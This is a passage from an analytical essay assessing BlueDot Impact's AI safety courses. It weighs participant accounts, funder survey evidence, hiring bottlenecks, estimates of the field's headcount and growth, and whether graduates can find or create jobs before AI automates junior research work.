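The main loss is the project. A finished project gives a newcomer something to show an employer and lets BlueDot see who can do the work. BlueDot removed projects from the main courses soon after learning how to get more people to finish them. Participants in June 2024 had already complained that 20 hours was too little for a substantial project and that they needed more technical help. The Project Sprint addresses both complaints by offering more time and a mentor, but only to those who get in. BlueDot does not appear to have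 published attendance or completion figures for the new courses, so it is hard to say whether the change has helped on balance.

BlueDot is also trying a much more intensive format, *Context Week*, which brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days in August and September 2026. They read primary sources, debated assigned positions, discussed their plans one-to-one with people in the field, and each drafted a memo on their career options. This is close to the help with motivation and judgement that the 2024 course struggled to provide, but for very few people.

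### What participants report

There are few independent accounts of the new courses, and most are by people who completed them. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, by a software engineer, is very positive. The engineer found that the discussions connected the readings to practice and brought out disagreements in the field, and that the schedule helped them keep going through a busy few weeks. The unit on interpretability led to a new project on how the internal circuits of neural networks generalise. This is a real change in what the engineer works on, but it is not yet a job, and the engineer had already read about AI safety before applying.

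*Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, by a microbiologist in Nigeria, is more mixed. The author liked the course's emphasis on incentives and institutions, and the pressure to turn ideas into a project. The resulting plan was to detect new diseases in places without laboratories or sewage monitoring by collecting samples in rural communities and sequencing them in a mobile lab.

The author also thought that discussions of AGI strategy often assume strong institutions and reliable infrastructure, which much of the world lacks. After the course, nobody in biosecurity had shown interest in the plan. The author was still unsure how useful BlueDot's community was, and thought it was biased towards certain kinds of people and places. BlueDot had helped the author form a plan but had not yet connected them to anyone who would support it, so the third step in its theory of change had so far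 failed in this case.

BlueDot Impact's podcast episode *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety* gives an example of the career change BlueDot hopes its courses will produce. In it, Milos Borenovic describes stepping down as a chief executive to work on AI safety and credits the courses with getting him into the field. He is now chief product officer at Lucid Computing, which works on trust and transparency in the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI. Such a move could be very valuable, but BlueDot chose the guest, and someone willing to give up a job as chief executive might have entered the field without the courses.

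Some of the benefit may come from the materials and a group to discuss them with, whoever runs it. *I made an AI safety fellowship* describes how an organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, used BlueDot's materials to run an eight-week course with about nine people a week. It took the organiser around 150 hours, and they called it the highest-impact thing they had done that year. Comparing BlueDot's participants with people in such groups could show how much BlueDot's selection, facilitators and introductions add.

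### Coefficient Giving's evidence

BlueDot's main funder has made a broader case for this kind of work, which it calls capacity-building. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker on the funder's capacity-building team, starts from the idea that a person may do more good by persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety than by spending the same time on research. The argument requires that programmes can change people's careers fairly reliably, and the grantmaker cites surveys and individual stories as evidence that they can.

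In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. In 2023, 60% named at least one programme or organisation funded by the team behind the survey. The most common were university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

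The survey is good evidence that some programmes matter to people who enter the field, but weaker evidence about how often they work, because it left out most people who attended a university group or took a course and then did something else. Respondents were also judging the causes of their own careers, and the funder was assessing its own grants.

The survey provides little direct evidence that BlueDot's courses lead people into AI safety work. Only 5 of the 329 respondents named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course among their four main influences. BlueDot had trained few people by 2023, many respondents had chosen their careers before the course existed, and some university groups taught its curriculum themselves, which could reasonably explain the low number. Even so, the strongest results are for groups and conferences where people meet in person. The grantmaker suspects that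 in-person events are especially good at getting people to seriously consider a career change after they have followed the subject online with more detachment.

The personal stories suggest faster entry into the field as much as new careers. One contributor says that a career grant and a governance fellowship made them useful much faster, but that they would probably have entered AI governance eventually. This resembles BlueDot's account of the 85 people in its 2022 study. Kidd likewise says that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety sooner. A study with a comparison group could also test for this effect by measuring how long people in each group take to find a first job.

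Kidd says Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS, and expects that it did the same for its other large grantees. Several commenters on Thomas-Walters's audit wanted the funder to release these analyses so that others could check them and programmes could learn from one another.

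## Whether the field can employ the graduates

Critics of training at BlueDot's scale argue that AI safety already has more capable newcomers than it can use, and that employers turn nearly all of them away because there are too few experienced people to supervise them. If the critics are right, a course that trains another thousand well-informed juniors mainly adds to the number of people who can't find jobs in the field.

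### Too few people to supervise newcomers

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from MATS, another training programme. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Most worked on technical safety and fewer on governance. He presents the result as a synthesis of impressions, with no statistics.

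A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so even organisations with money to spend look for people who need little supervision. They also give more weight to a strong reference from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate than to credentials, interviews or even publications. Some larger organisations, by contrast, could have supervised more people but had reached internal limits on headcount.

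A BlueDot facilitator who has led five discussions can judge whether someone argues well, but not whether they can run a research project. Some employers found even three-month fellowships too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision.

BlueDot got similar answers from employers in its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Hiring managers most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They did not require years of experience in AI safety, and would accept a strong record in another field or a few impressive projects. BlueDot says these employers treat its AGI Strategy course as a strong signal of motivation. That signal helps applicants who already have a strong record, but taking the course cannot provide that record.

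Graduates who want to do research usually need more training first, and must compete for places there too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, forecasts that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, although many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Kairos (2026), a field-building organisation, received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, its research mentoring programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose.

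### What applicants describe

Individual accounts show what this is like for applicants, but they are anecdotes, and people who found work easily have less reason to write one. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to enter the field as a freelance web designer. Marais redesigned websites for two organisations without pay, took career advice, attended a conference, completed BlueDot's short course and applied for AGI Strategy. Advisers repeatedly said the field needed these skills. By June 2026 Marais had some promising leads but no paid contract.

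Several people who replied had similar stories. One had met mid-career and senior people, through BlueDot's courses and elsewhere, who wanted to contribute but could not find a way into the field after the introductory programmes. Another suspected that the field selects people who can get through a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. A hiring manager doubted the common advice to write publicly and thought applicants should show success in the kind of work they want to do.

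An episode of BlueDot Impact's podcast *BlueDot Stories* (2025) features an AI ethics and safety manager at Google DeepMind who has a politics degree and was rejected from 700 jobs before she got in. Few people would keep applying after that many rejections.

### Jobs that employers struggle to fill

Others argue that employers are also short of people, mostly for work other than junior research. Kairos argued in April 2026 that generalists had become the field's biggest talent gap. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an event page from the same year, says that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract only a few.

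*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* distinguishes two kinds of operations work. An organisation can usually hire an accountant or lawyer from outside the field. But someone who runs a fellowship or recruits researchers has to judge which people and projects matter, so employers usually want that person to know AI safety already. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially scarce, since most candidates are either junior people committed to the cause or experienced people with little attachment to it.

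The training system contributes to this shortage. Most fellowships select for research ability, and they also give people contacts, knowledge of the field and proof of commitment. A good manager who would make a mediocre researcher therefore misses out on all three and often has to rely on personal connections. Meanwhile, some people who enter as researchers end up running organisations, although research skill is weak evidence that someone can manage.

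Policy jobs have their own requirements. Barnes's 2025 survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, found that employers had trouble hiring people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, EU citizens who knew the field, and people who would make great chiefs of staff. AI companies also need information security staff. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, nearly half of these companies' posts on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, yet very few programmes teach them. None of BlueDot's current courses is specifically about information security.

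The survey is the best evidence that BlueDot can help to fill these gaps. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* lists BlueDot's courses first among the programmes that respondents recommended several times. Several respondents told Barnes that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI to be hired for work other than technical AI research. Teichman's interviewees set a higher standard, but they were mostly technical, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

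Grantmakers are scarcer still. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 worldwide. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years. Coefficient Giving alone expected to direct about $1 billion from its main funding partner to AI work in 2026. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

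Readers challenged this account. One, who sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations, including MATS, that could each make good use of another $10 million. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some organisations want other donors, some uses of money fall below its standard, and staff lack time to reassess every grantee every few months. The shortage of grantmakers is therefore partly due to how carefully the funder wants to choose grants.

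The evidence on founders is thinner. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found many anecdotes about a founder shortage but no solid data, and identified no incubator that had reported a shortage. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them.

### Why employers reject so many people and still have vacancies

Employers want several uncommon traits in one person. Suppose that 500 people apply for a job running a fellowship, and that one in ten has managed similar projects, one in ten knows the field well, and one in five would accept the salary. If these traits are unrelated, the employer can expect one suitable applicant, though many of the other 499 may be talented.

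Unfilled senior roles also reduce the number of junior jobs. A good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers, and without a research manager, junior staff have no supervisor. Coefficient Giving has hired grantmakers straight from university and says they did well, but it can hire only a limited number before it needs more experienced managers.

Poor matching makes things worse. A reader commenting on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* called this an "employment marketplace failure", in which skilled people who want to work are not matched to a role. BlueDot acknowledges on its event page that the way into generalist jobs is largely informal and depends on referrals. Kairos is piloting a shared database of promising participants and applicants, which should help people whom one programme rejects but another would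 want.

Some applicants suspect that employers are too choosy. In reply to Coefficient Giving's post, one argued that an organisation isn't short of talent if it leaves a supposedly critical job open despite having a qualified applicant. The criticism is fair where a vacancy costs as much as Coefficient Giving says. An employer losing tens of millions of dollars' worth of grants a year could afford to train some people who are nearly good enough, if it has someone to train them.

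### How many new jobs there are

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 FTEs in 2025, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. It modelled technical staff as growing by 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would add about 230 places in the next year. McAleese estimated that the field had 400 FTEs in 2022, which implies growth of 40% a year to 2025. Another year at that rate would add about 440 places. The lower rate may be more accurate, because McAleese later raised the estimates for earlier years.

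BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024. If a quarter of them, or 875, took jobs in AI safety, they would need two to four times as many jobs as the field was adding. People who leave also free up jobs, but if 15% of the 1,100 people in the field left each year, that would free up only about 165. This further suggests that BlueDot's 25% claim covers jobs outside AI safety, unless McAleese missed a large part of the field.

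McAleese probably did miss some people. A reader of Coefficient Giving's post extrapolated the count to about 1,400 FTEs for 2026. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought this too low, partly because McAleese had undercounted safety staff at AI companies and researchers in universities. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* gives a range of 1,100 to a few thousand, and BlueDot estimated two to three thousand in October 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no reliable headcount for 2026.

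A field of 3,000 people growing by 40% a year would add 1,200 jobs in a year, enough for all 875 graduates. But the graduates would compete for them with the 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships, some of whom are also BlueDot graduates.

Job advertisements are more encouraging. Barnes counted over 300 AI safety roles on the 80,000 Hours board in September 2025. *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, a personal web page and so a weak source, put the number at 400 in mid-2026. If the board always had 400 open roles and each stayed open for three months, there would be 1,600 a year. Many will require experience that most graduates lack, and some only replace people who have left. The field could plausibly hire several hundred BlueDot graduates a year if they had the right backgrounds, but it could not hire both a quarter of everyone BlueDot now trains and most of the fellows.

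BlueDot's targets assume much faster growth. It planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles during 2025, which would have nearly doubled the field by McAleese's count if all of those roles had been in AI safety. To grow from 2,000 people at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2030, the workforce would have to multiply by about 2.2 every year.

| End of year | Needed to reach 100,000 | At 40% growth | At 21% growth |
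|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2026 | 4,400 | 2,800 | 2,400 |
| 2027 | 9,600 | 3,900 | 2,900 |
| 2028 | 20,900 | 5,500 | 3,500 |
| 2029 | 45,700 | 7,700 | 4,300 |
| 2030 | 100,000 | 10,800 | 5,200 |

The field had two to three thousand people in October 2026, already well behind this path. It would now have to grow roughly 2.5-fold every year.

Supervision would become much harder at that speed. In a workforce that grows to 2.2 times its size in a year, more than half the people are new, and each existing worker has to train 1.2 newcomers on average. At 21% growth, there are about five existing workers for each newcomer.

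Salaries would be a problem too. Kairos offers its generalists at least $105,000. At that salary, 100,000 people would cost $10.5 billion a year before any other expenses, about ten times what Coefficient Giving expected to direct to AI work from its main partner in 2026. Philanthropists could pay for a field several times its present size, but governments and companies would have to employ most of a workforce of 100,000.

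### Whether graduates can create their own jobs

BlueDot Impact responds that newcomers should not wait for vacancies. It advises them to start from a problem they want to solve, and its About us page adds that they should then "choose one and get going". On this view, a graduate who starts a useful organisation increases the number of jobs by creating work for others. *BlueDot Stories* gives the example of two quantitative analysts who left Bank of America to found Exona Labs, which helps insurers price the risks of AI.

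The funding outlook for these graduates is encouraging. BlueDot's career transition grants average about $63,000, so giving one to each of 875 graduates would cost $55 million a year. That is more than three quarters of all the money BlueDot has raised, but about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to direct to AI in 2026.

Choosing whom to fund is harder. Coefficient Giving says that creating a new grantee, by finding a gap, recruiting a founder and helping them start, takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. BlueDot's advice therefore adds to the work of grantmakers, who are among the scarcest people in the field. BlueDot can take on some of that work by making small grants itself and sharing what it learns about the recipients.

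The field would also have to found new organisations quickly. The organisations in McAleese's count have about ten FTEs each on average. At that size, employing 875 more people would take nearly 90 new organisations a year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that the field founds in the low tens a year and that only a few turn out to be impactful. Each new organisation would need a capable leader, which is why BlueDot's startup studio looked for serial entrepreneurs, and few recent graduates of a 25-hour course fit that description.

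Mentoring is the weakest point. Research taste is one of the skills employers most want, and people seem to learn it largely from someone who already has it. A graduate with a grant and no supervisor may work for a year on a badly chosen project without realizing it. BlueDot's weekly reports and advice help, but its staff of 20 could not closely supervise hundreds of people. Kairos is hiring research managers to support less experienced mentors in SPAR. It also plans to open an incubator in early 2027 for non-technical projects whose founders already know the field well.

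The advice suits experienced professionals best, since they need less supervision and have a record that funders can judge. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends inviting them to a short workshop, offering a grant like BlueDot's to those who want to switch careers, and then matching them with co-founders or advisers. It argues that fellowships fail this group by asking them to leave their jobs for a three-month programme with no secure post afterwards. One commenter replied that some of this friction is useful because it shows who is committed. That may be true, but the friction also keeps out committed people with families to support.

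### Whether there is enough time

Graduates also have to start contributing before AI systems do much of the work they are training for. When Kairos started in 2024, it expected its most promising participants to need one to three years before they contributed much. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency and will leave university or a well-paid job to start sooner. The estimate covers only the strongest participants, roughly the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in its programme for university organisers. Kairos gave it while explaining why it was expanding, so it had some reason to be optimistic.

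Even five to nine months may be slow for research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who finishes AGI Strategy in December 2026 and follows Kairos's faster schedule would begin useful work between May and September 2027.

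Junior technical jobs are the most exposed to automation by AI. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for them to fall within two to five years, and said that experienced engineers already get more out of AI tools because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. Work that depends on persuading officials, running organisations or stockpiling equipment may keep its value longer. If demand for junior staff does fall that soon, BlueDot's courses are more useful to an experienced professional who lacks only knowledge of the field than to a student who would still need two fellowships to get hired.
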